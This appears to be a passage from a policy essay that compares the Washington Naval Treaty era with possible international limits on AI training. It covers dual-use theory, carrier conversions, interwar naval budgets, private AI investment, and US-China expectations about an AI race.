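Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label explains little by itself. They instead rate technologies on two dimensions.

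Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is.

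A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and monitoring is riskier when integration is high, because inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many others or about trade secrets.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted prospect for arms control | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Best | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
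| High | High | Modest, with little or no inspection | 16 | Ships, artillery, aircraft |
| Low | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspection | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Low | High | Worst, a "dead zone" | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

The study covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Vaynman and Volpe divided some of them by period or type, which produced 29 episodes. One episode, metal ships, runs from 1869 to 2020.

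The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in 1972.

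By contrast, American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled in 1978 and 1979, partly because the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The two governments signed a second missile treaty in June 1979, so their rivalry alone does not explain the failure.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in the supposed dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no working verification. By that standard, either a treaty or the absence of one could confirm their prediction. Their integration measure also concerns what inspectors might learn rather than what civilians would lose under a limit, although a technology with many uses will usually score high on both.

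### Did warships have a civilian counterpart?

A battleship had no civilian use. Its guns and armour were useless to a shipping company, and yards built it to a special design. Ships in general, however, had many civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore rate ships as easy to distinguish by military or civilian use and as highly integrated into the civilian economy. For such a technology, their theory predicts a treaty that relies on unilateral monitoring, and governments signed such a treaty in 1922. This match is not independent support for Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the naval treaties, since Vaynman co-wrote both studies and the later one cites the earlier.

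The treaty avoided most of the dual-use problem because it limited a finished product with one purpose and did not restrict steel, marine engines or shipyards. The Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had a harder task, because the Versailles treaty also restricted the manufacture of arms. Many of the 7,000 factories concerned could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery intended for war, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines could serve both purposes. According to the historian Richard Shuster, cited by Vaynman and Volpe, the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the cover of railway work.

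AI chips resemble the lathes more than the battleships. So does a general-purpose model, which people can put to work on almost anything.

### Guns on liners

Some civilian ships could be altered to fight. Before the First World War, Britain subsidised fast liners that the navy could arm if war came. Article XIV of the 1922 treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for stiffening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

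The exception was safe because a liner with 6-inch guns was no match for a capital ship. In November 1939 the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* sank one such liner, the *Rawalpindi*, within an hour. Converted merchant ships were more useful in smaller roles. In both world wars, armed vessels called Q-ships posed as ordinary merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface. In the Second World War, some tankers and grain ships flew a civilian flag while carrying aircraft to hunt submarines.

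### Ships that became aircraft carriers

Aircraft carriers were easier to improvise than battleships, because a carrier was essentially a large, fast hull with a hangar and a flat deck. Article IX allowed each power to convert two condemned ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The United States finished the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as carriers in 1927. Together they used 66,000 of the 135,000 tons of carriers that the treaty allowed the United States.

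The conversions were lawful, but the two ships displaced about 36,000 tons each. The US Navy justified the excess with a clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack. That clause covered rebuilding ships that a navy already had and was keeping, so applying it to unfinished ships stretched its meaning.

Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi* into carriers. An earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* on its slip in 1923, so Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. Japan declared each carrier at 26,900 tons, just below the ordinary limit of 27,000. On those figures, the two ships took up about two-thirds of Japan's carrier allowance of 81,000 tons.

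With little of that allowance left, Japan built other ships that it could later convert into carriers. Between 1933 and 1935 it laid down the *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* as submarine tenders, which supply and repair submarines, and all three had become carriers by the end of 1942. The navy also paid 60 per cent of the building costs of two liners, the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. In return, the designers strengthened the main deck and left extra height between decks. The navy bought both liners in 1941 and completed them the next year as the carriers *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō*. They could make only about 25 knots, compared with 34 for Japan's best purpose-built carriers.

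| Ships | Conversion | Was it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | Battlecruisers finished as carriers in 1927 | Yes, under Article IX, though their weight depended on a doubtful reading |
| *Akagi*, *Kaga* | Battlecruiser and battleship finished as carriers in 1927 and 1928 | Yes, under Article IX |
| *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki*, *Takasaki* | Tenders converted between 1940 and 1942 | Yes, because the treaties had lapsed, but the original designs are open to question |
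| *Kashiwara Maru*, *Izumo Maru* | Liners laid down in 1939 and finished as carriers in 1942 | Yes, because no naval treaty bound Japan |

The tenders are the hardest to judge, because Japan designed them while the treaties were in force. Article XIV covered only merchant ships. Article XI exempted vessels "not specifically built as fighting ships" from the limit of 10,000 tons, so a tender's status depended on its intended purpose. The 1930 treaty added physical tests, and an auxiliary designed to exceed 20 knots lost its exemption. The *Tsurugizaki* eventually received engines meant to drive it at 29 knots. If Japan already planned that speed in 1934, the ship did not qualify for the exemption, but the treaty limits had expired by the time it entered service in 1939.

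Even the liners would have been hard to judge under Article XIV, because a strengthened deck might have been a preparation for "warlike armaments" or might have had no military purpose.

### Why the same conference did not limit aircraft

The delegates at Washington also considered limiting the numbers, character and use of aircraft, and Aviation Week (1922) published their sub-committee's report on the subject. In December 1921 a Press Association cable, *Air Forces*, had reported that the experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes each nation should have. Civil aeroplanes were easy to convert to military use, so an effective limit would have had to cover them too, and the experts did not want to hold back civil aviation.

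Aircraft therefore posed both dual-use problems, while battleships posed neither. Within a few weeks, the same governments limited battleships but not aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because aircraft were also cheap and easy to hide, and nobody yet knew how much they would matter in war. It also fits poorly with Vaynman and Volpe's rating of military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, though that rating suits the combat jets of the late Cold War better than the wood-and-canvas aeroplanes of 1921.

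New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), called the failure to limit aircraft "a matter for regret" in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. He warned that the naval treaty restricted the battleship but left aircraft, potentially its most dangerous enemy, free to develop. His warning proved correct in 1941, when aircraft from six Japanese carriers, including the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, attacked the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. A ceiling on AI training could similarly push developers towards whatever it did not cover, such as letting existing models compute for longer on each question.

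### What the theory can tell us about AI

AI as a whole was not one of Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies. They included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components, enabling technologies such as electricity, support systems and means of production. They did rate some of the excluded technologies as examples, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and judged both to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

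No arms control treaty limits such technologies, so including them would have made the theory look better. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because governments had seen little benefit in limiting them. The same objection applies to using the theory on AI. There is no treaty limiting electricity because hardly anyone wanted one, but some governments may come to want limits on advanced AI.

Vaynman and Volpe still predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike until somebody examines how they work, and that letting a rival do so could expose secrets in many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, as Trump and Xi did in Shenzhen when they pledged to keep humans involved in military decisions. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under such rules, other states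 can respond only after the damage is done.

The forecast is about controls on military applications. Under a ceiling or a warning agreement, monitors would have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, which is hard, but they would not have to identify military applications.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) supports moving the line in this way. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, applies the two dimensions to foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. He looks for differences between civilian and military use at four points: a model's inputs, its capabilities, the products built on it and its deployment. He finds compute more promising than the other inputs, data and algorithms, but notes that computers used to model the climate could also run military simulations. Measuring compute can therefore show a project's size but not its purpose.

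### One model, many uses

A liner was a different ship from a cruiser, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate civilian version. The same model can write a company's software, help a child with fractions and find flaws in a bank's network, which a security team would repair and a criminal would use to break in. In Hickey's examples, a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence.

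Converting an AI model from civilian to military use can also be very fast. A person can change a model's task by typing a different instruction, although a reliable military system may still need further training, special equipment and months of tests. Japan needed over a year to turn its liners into carriers, and an observer could have watched the work. In the Anthropic case of June 2026, the public and restricted models differed by little more than added safeguards.

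Civilian use of AI is growing quickly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

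The measured benefits are smaller than the adoption figures might suggest. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Profits and downloads don't capture some benefits, such as a better explanation for a student or an hour saved at home. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that losing any particular use of AI would be a large loss.

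### Limiting new training but keeping existing models

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". They point out that the arms treaties signed between 1868 and 1936 restricted weapons or their use in war but did not restrict the underlying science. A ceiling agreement would depart from that pattern because it would limit the making of a general technology.

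A limit on training runs would still be much milder than a ban. If two governments forbade runs above 10^27 operations, they would not have to decide whether a run was civilian or military, since both would count equally. Companies could keep selling existing models, and schools, hospitals and programmers could keep using them. Nearly four in five American firms did not yet use AI on the Census measure, so the benefits could keep spreading for years without a more capable model. Specialised science would also continue. The original training of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^24 operations.

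This answers much of the objection about civilian uses, but the level of the limit matters. A developer could do the 10^26-operation run from the earlier example under a limit of 10^27. Under the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty, developers would struggle to replace many of today's models as they went out of date.

A ceiling at any level would rule out the benefits that only larger models could provide. Nobody can list those benefits in advance, but they might include new medicines, or software repairs that present models cannot find. The parties could not keep the benefits without the dangers, because both would come from the same training run.

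The loss would also grow over time. The table illustrates this with invented growth rates. Civilian benefits are worth 100 today and grow by 30 per cent a year if developers can train larger models, or by 15 per cent a year under a ceiling, as more people adopt existing models.

| Years after signing | Annual benefits without a ceiling | Annual benefits under a ceiling | Forgone that year |
|---|---|---|---|
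| 1 | 130 | 115 | 15 |
| 3 | 220 | 152 | 68 |
| 5 | 371 | 201 | 170 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 405 | 974 |

On these figures, the ceiling sacrifices few benefits at first, but after five years the benefits lost each year exceed those AI provides today. The naval treaties did not impose a growing loss on civilians, because civilians had no use for battleships in either 1922 or 1936. Maintaining an AI ceiling would therefore require a stronger motive than adopting it.

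Better algorithms would reduce the civilian loss by letting developers get more from legal training runs, but they would also make the ceiling on those runs less effective. The MIRI draft's restrictions on algorithm research would therefore add to the civilian loss.

Governments would probably face demands to exempt medical or scientific training runs from the ceiling. An exemption based on purpose would require monitors to judge what a large general model was for, which a limit on scale was meant to avoid. Japan's tenders show how a state can use such an exemption. If the parties wanted exceptions, they would do better to define them by something measurable, as the 1930 treaty did with speed, or to approve each run jointly and keep the resulting model under shared control.

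The naval powers could also plan to revise the ceiling, and Article XXI of the 1922 treaty required them to meet after eight years to consider changes in technology. An AI agreement would need reviews far sooner, and each one would reopen the argument between those who feared the next models and those who wanted to use them. A warning agreement would avoid that argument, because it would leave developers free to train the models and would burden civilians with little beyond the expense and delay of monitoring.

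## Public budgets after 1918 and private investment in AI

The ceiling on battleships saved taxpayers money, whereas a ceiling on AI training would deprive civilians of some benefits. US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) judge in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that financial concerns "played the largest role" in the victors' wish to avoid a naval race. AI companies are spending far more than the navies did, but the money is mostly private, which affects the prospects for a treaty more than the amount does.

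### How expense turns into willingness

Expense makes people want limits only if they feel the cost, expect it to grow and see too little return. Even then, a government can save money by cutting its own programme. It needs an agreement only if it is afraid to stop while a rival carries on.

The table gives approximate naval spending, rounded from the governments' accounts.

| Financial year beginning in | Britain | Japan | United States |
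|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | £155 million | ¥315 million | $735 million |
| 1920 | £90 million | ¥405 million | $650 million |
| 1921 | £80 million | ¥484 million | $475 million |
| 1922 | £55 million | ¥375 million | $335 million |

British and American spending was already falling before the conference, as the two countries wound down their wartime fleets. Japan's rose by half in two years. The British worried about the cost of the new ships they would need if the United States and Japan kept building.

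### Britain's debts and the Ten Year Rule

Britain's national debt grew from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7.4 billion in 1919, and by 1921 interest took up close to a third of central government spending. Britain owed more than $4 billion of this debt to the United States, its main naval rival. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, feared that the Americans might respond to a naval race by demanding harsh repayment terms, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

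In August 1919 the cabinet gave an instruction, later known as the Ten Year Rule, to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war within ten years. Ministers also set the navy a spending target of £60 million a year. The Treasury could cite the rule against almost any request for new weapons, and in 1928 Churchill, as Chancellor, had the ten-year period restart every day. The government dropped the rule in 1932.

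British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and most politicians and newspapers believed the government had to spend less before the economy could recover. That August, Lloyd George appointed a committee of businessmen to find savings. Its chairman, Sir Eric Geddes, had run the Admiralty during the war. The committee recommended cuts of about £87 million, including £21 million from the navy, and the cabinet was considering them while its delegates negotiated in Washington.

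A naval race would have increased spending. Admiral Jellicoe, whom the British government sent round the world in 1919 to survey the empire's naval needs, wanted sixteen capital ships in the Pacific. He put the running costs at £14 million a year, according to John Maurer's essay in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). That was nearly a quarter of the spending target for the whole navy, and it excluded the cost of new ships and bases.

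Lloyd George also thought that the age of the capital ship was over and that naval technology was changing too fast to justify the expense of the ships. His admirals disagreed, but he did not trust their advice on the subject.

### Katō's admission

Japan's navy budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all state spending. The eight-eight plan called for sixteen ships, none more than eight years old, so Japan would have had to build an average of two a year indefinitely.

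A financial panic in the spring of 1920 ended Japan's wartime boom. The Japanese finance ministry's official history says that government spending still grew in 1920 and 1921, and that the government relied on bonds and loans. According to The National Interest, the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921, and the government was seeking loans from Wall Street.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, won approval for the eight-eight plan. The historian Sadao Asada judges that he was also the first to see that it would remain a "paper plan". In February 1919 Katō told a budget subcommittee of the Diet that Japan could not keep up with the United States. He later complained that Japan's wealth had not grown as fast as its naval spending, and said he was at his "wit's end".

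In public Katō could sound much firmer. *Japan Will Finish*, a newspaper report from Tokyo, describes him insisting in January 1921 that Japan must complete the programme whatever the Americans did. In March both houses of the Diet passed, without a division, a budget that gave half the national revenue to armaments, as the Auckland Star reported in *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921). Katō had reason to sound determined, since he wanted money from the Diet and might soon have to bargain with the Americans. By October the government was drafting another budget, with 32 per cent for the navy and 18 per cent for the army. It admitted it was unsure it could raise the money, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Budget* (1921).

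The savings came quickly after the treaty. The finance ministry's history records that cuts to the army and navy freed about ¥71 million in the 1923 budget. Together with savings elsewhere, this let the government put ¥42 million back into debt repayment, add ¥30 million to its support for schools, spend more on flood control and cut taxes by about ¥15 million. The taxes it abolished included one on lamp oil that fell mainly on the poor. Takei Daisuke, a naval paymaster who had gone to Washington with the delegation, called the treaty a saviour for the country's finances.

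The Japanese navy kept part of the savings. In the 1922 financial year it moved ¥34.8 million from battleships to other vessels, and more than four-fifths of that went to cruisers and destroyers, according to the historian Koike Seiichi. The eight-eight plan had allowed ¥80 million for twelve cruisers. After the treaty, the navy planned eleven, most of them larger, for ¥171 million. A government short of money may agree to limit its most expensive weapon and still spend heavily on the next most expensive.

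### The United States could have paid

Twelve of the fifteen unfinished American capital ships were less than 40 per cent complete, so finishing the 1916 programme would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars on top of the $330 million already spent. The country could afford this, as the federal government took in about $509 million more than it spent in the financial year ending June 1921.

Congress wanted to spend less on the navy. The country was in recession, and voters wanted lower military spending. For the year beginning in July 1921, the Senate voted the navy about $494 million, but the final act allowed only $410 million. Congress also voted overwhelmingly for Senator William Borah's resolution asking the president to seek naval cuts with Britain and Japan. Hughes believed that Congress would never fund major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, so he gave up little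 that he expected to get when he agreed to freeze fortifications there.

According to The Diplomat's *Will a New Washington Naval Treaty Stop the South China Sea Arms Race?* (2017), a naval race might have bankrupted London and Tokyo, while the Americans had the money but "little interest" in spending it. A government that is unwilling to pay, rather than unable, can change its mind. President Harding wanted the American offer to prove his good faith so that, if the other powers refused it, Congress would support his building plans. A British refusal could have increased American naval spending, but it would not have given Japan more money.

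"Bankrupted" is probably too strong for Britain. Its leaders thought a naval race would mean higher taxes or more borrowing and slow the recovery, but they had not ruled one out.

### Would tight budgets have stopped the race anyway?

Like Costlow, the political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that domestic politics would have restrained battleship building even without the treaty. Maurer disagrees, and the British record supports him. After the war, Britain cancelled three unfinished battlecruisers of the *Hood* class and kept its naval budgets low, partly in the hope that the Americans would slow down too. They did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided that it would have to compete by building at least eight capital ships and perhaps twelve.

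Tight budgets also did not determine the kind of agreement the powers reached. Maurer points out that most officials expected any treaty to let the Americans finish the 1916 programme, with the others building in response. A smaller build-up would have saved some money. The deep cuts came from Hughes's proposal, though Britain and Japan would probably not have welcomed it so quickly if they had been rich.

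### What AI costs, and who is paying

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) cites the Financial Times's total for their capital spending, which covers all buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans again in July.

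Revenue figures for the developers are less reliable. Most are run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, so they make a company that is growing fast and may not keep its customers look stronger than it is. The figures below come from Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The estimate of OpenAI's loss starts from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and its share of OpenAI's losses cut its profit by $3.1 billion in one quarter.

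| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2025 | About $410 billion | Company accounts, mostly audited |
| Their planned capital spending, 2026 | About $725 billion | Company forecasts after first-quarter results |
| OpenAI's revenue run rate, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Statement by its finance chief, unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue run rate, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
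| Anthropic's revenue run rate, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's loss, July to September 2025 | Roughly $11 billion to $12 billion | Inferred from Microsoft's unaudited quarterly accounts |

OpenAI's loss may include accounting charges as well as cash spending, but it is still large enough to show that rapid revenue growth does not mean a profit.

If the buildings and equipment last five years on average, $725 billion of spending has to bring in roughly $145 billion a year to cover its own cost, before power, staff and interest. The two developers' reported run rates add up to about $135 billion. The comparison is loose, because the four companies also earn money from advertising and ordinary cloud services, and some of the developers' revenue goes on salaries and research. Each further year of spending at this rate would add another $145 billion to the annual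 revenue required.

AI investors therefore feel the cost and expect it to grow, as the British cabinet did in 1921. Unlike the cabinet, which was funding battlecruisers, they expect a financial return. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

### Why private spending does not push governments towards a treaty

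The planned $725 billion is about a tenth of what the American federal government spends in a year, but very little of it comes from the federal budget. Governments that signed the naval treaty could use the savings to cut taxes or pay off debt, whereas a government that signed an AI ceiling would save almost nothing and might lose tax revenue, since construction and company profits would probably fall. Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister during the conference, wanted to move money from the armed forces to schools and infrastructure because he thought they would do more for the economy. Many governments now see AI as a productive investment, as Takahashi saw schools and infrastructure.

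Companies can feel trapped in a race, as navies did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly. A company in this position might be glad if everyone spent less, but an agreement with its competitors to restrict investment could break competition law. Governments would have to arrange or permit the limit, and they have little financial reason of their own to do so.

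AI companies would also stop wanting to save money if their investment paid off. A battleship could never become profitable, so a treasury had no reason to delay cuts in the hope of a return.

### Could governments start to feel the cost?

The public already bears some of the cost of AI investment through shortages of electricity and memory chips. PJM runs the power grid across thirteen American states and Washington, D.C. The price that power stations there receive for being available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day in the year starting June 2024 to about $270 the following year. PJM's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Data centres also compete with makers of phones and computers for memory chips.

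These costs could make governments want fewer data centres, but governments can limit construction without a treaty. A state can refuse a building permit, or charge a data centre more for its grid connection, without knowing what China is doing. Shortages also slow the race without any agreement. If a developer cannot get power for its next site, its government would not save it any money by promising that the site will not be built. A shortage would give governments a motive for agreement only if they responded with large public programmes to build power stations and chip factories, and then tired of paying for them.

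Public guarantees could put the cost on state budgets more directly. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might guarantee the financing of AI chips, with taxpayers covering lenders' losses. She soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

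Governments have spent public money on chips, though, sometimes as investors. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025. China set up a third national chip fund in 2024 with ¥344 billion, about $47 billion. A government that has invested in these companies might oppose limits in order to protect its stake. The fiscal motive for limits would be strongest if a state paid for AI systems that it kept secret and could not sell. Taxpayers would then pay a growing bill and get no revenue in return, much as they did for battleships, and a ceiling would save them money.

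### Agreement or only a slower race?

A collapse in AI investment would probably slow the race without producing a treaty. Britain wanted an agreement in 1921 because it faced a large shipbuilding bill and was afraid to stop building unless its rivals did too. After an AI crash, investors would already have stopped funding development, so governments would gain little financially by agreeing to stop.

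The race might not slow by much, either. If the four companies' spending fell to half the level planned for 2026, it would still be about $360 billion, not far below the 2025 total. The chips already in data centres would keep working, and bankrupt owners might sell theirs cheaply, so developers with little money could find it easier to train large models.

After 1929, governments that had limited their navies to save money turned to shipbuilding to create jobs. In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt assigned $238 million of emergency public-works money to new warships. Another danger is that an American government facing unemployed builders and failing data-centre companies might similarly rescue the AI industry, especially if China's state funds kept paying for Chinese development.

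A crash could still make a ceiling easier to accept. Investors would expect less profit from larger models, so companies would have less to lose from a limit. But somebody would need another reason to propose one, such as fear of what the models could do. A warning agreement depends less on the market, because governments that agree to disclose training runs are not trying to save money on them.

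## Who expected to win an unrestrained race

In 1921, Britain, Japan and the United States all expected that American wealth would let the United States build the strongest fleet if it chose to. Britain and Japan therefore had good reason to settle. Lists of the conditions behind the naval treaty often omit this shared expectation. The United States leads in AI in late 2026, but China's leaders have not conceded that they would lose a race, and the American president wants to win it.

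### Harding's threat

About a month before the Washington conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist his plan off the record. He would first talk to the other naval powers "sweetly and patiently", as Maurer and Maurer quote him. If they refused to agree, he would tell them that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

British and Japanese leaders believed the Americans could win an unrestrained naval race. Austen Chamberlain, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought that America's greater wealth would almost certainly let it "outstrip us in the race". Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, thought it a "foregone conclusion" that Japan could not compete.

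Katō wanted a treaty, so he had a motive to sound pessimistic. The cable in which naval leaders in Tokyo gave up their 70 per cent ratio is better evidence, because they did not want to make that concession. In the passage Costlow quotes, they warn that insisting on the ratio could start a more intense race, and that Japan obviously "cannot compete with the United States numerically". In Costlow's view, the prospect of losing the race and then having to bargain from a worse position pushed Japan and Britain to negotiate.

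Harding's threat was more convincing abroad than at home, where Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships. Such a threat also did not guarantee a treaty. Admiral Jones made much the same threat before the Geneva conference of 1927, which failed.

### Why a likely loser wants a fixed ratio

A country that expects to fall behind can use a treaty to stop the gap from growing. Katō told his colleagues that Japan was far weaker than Britain and the United States, so it would gain by keeping them "tied down" to a 10:10:6 ratio, even though its own share was the smallest.

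An example with invented figures shows how much this depended on what Japan expected the Americans to do. Suppose that Japan's fleet would fall to 40 per cent of American strength if both countries built as fast as they could, and rise to 90 per cent if only Japan did. If *q* is the chance that the United States would build, the average strength Japan can expect without a treaty is

0.4*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*).

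| Chance that the United States builds (*q*) | Japan's expected strength without a treaty | Would a ratio of 60 per cent be better for Japan? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 60% | No difference |
| 0.3 | 75% | No |

The money Japan saved by not racing would make it willing to accept a somewhat lower ratio than these figures suggest.

The likely winner of a race has less reason to sign a treaty, because it trades a larger lead for a smaller one. The United States could gain from signing only if winning would be expensive or unpopular at home, and in 1921 it was both. American leaders also had reason to doubt that Congress would pay for the ships. If Japan put the probability that Congress would pay (*q*) at 0.9 and the Americans privately put it at 0.5, limiting Japan's fleet to 60 per cent of the American fleet would look favourable to both. Without a treaty, Japan would expect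 to end up with 45 per cent, while the United States would expect Japan to reach 65 per cent.

### When Japan stopped believing the threat

Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Katō Kanji, an admiral who advised the delegation and was no relation to the navy minister, reportedly shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Costlow notes that Japan also changed its official description of the United States from a hypothetical enemy to an inevitable one while negotiating the treaty. Japan kept to the ratio as long as its leaders thought they would do worse without one.

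Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and the naval leaders who later gained control rejected his forecast. According to Maurer and Maurer, they argued that American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on a large navy. They had some grounds for this view, as the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Costlow quotes, found that American naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. Kaufman thought this restraint may have tempted Japan into a race.

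President Franklin Roosevelt put emergency money into warships in 1933, and in March 1934 Congress authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits, so Maurer and Maurer simplify a little when they say that he at first confirmed Japanese suspicions by holding back in the hope of drawing Japan into new talks. But Congress still had to fund the ships, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. American leaders still expected to win any race, but Japan's naval leaders doubted that the Americans would enter one. In terms of the example, Japan's estimate of *q* had fallen too low for 60 per cent to look attractive.

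Congress eventually voted, in July 1940, to expand the US Navy by about 70 per cent. In September 1941, three months before Japan attacked the United States, Japanese officials warned their leaders that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan would then have to surrender "without a fight", they wrote in a paper that Costlow quotes.

A government that expects to lose a building race may settle, or it may attack while it is still strong enough. Japan's leaders expected to lose one in both 1921 and 1941, but they signed a treaty the first time and went to war the second. In 1921 the Americans were offering to scrap ships, and Japan could keep a fleet strong enough to defend its own waters. By 1941 Japan had a temporary lead in ships ready for battle, would not give up its war in China, and could no longer buy American oil.

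Maurer and Maurer conclude that arms control has historically depended on rivals fearing American power, and they recommend building up American forces, including AI, to make future agreements possible. This advice suits battleships better than AI. Battleships took years to build, so Harding could threaten to build them and negotiate before most of them existed. An AI developer that raced ahead to strengthen its government's bargaining position might create a dangerous system before the talks produced an agreement.

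### What each side says about the AI lead

American officials say their country is ahead and should stay there. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. When a reporter asked President Trump the next day about slowing or regulating the industry, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not name any. A day later he called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

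Two months later Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also noted that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, and guessed that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind", as Reuters reported.

The estimated lead in models is much shorter. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally give a similar figure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the United States had a "comfortable lead" in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close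 significantly by 2024 (The Siasat Daily, *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*).

Chinese state media describe the same gap as almost closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This is consistent with the estimate of six months, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Rankings also change quickly. *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. It quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

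Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed for The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says that China runs models outsiders cannot see, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than it appears. American developers have unreleased models too. In 1921, by contrast, each navy knew almost exactly which ships the others had.

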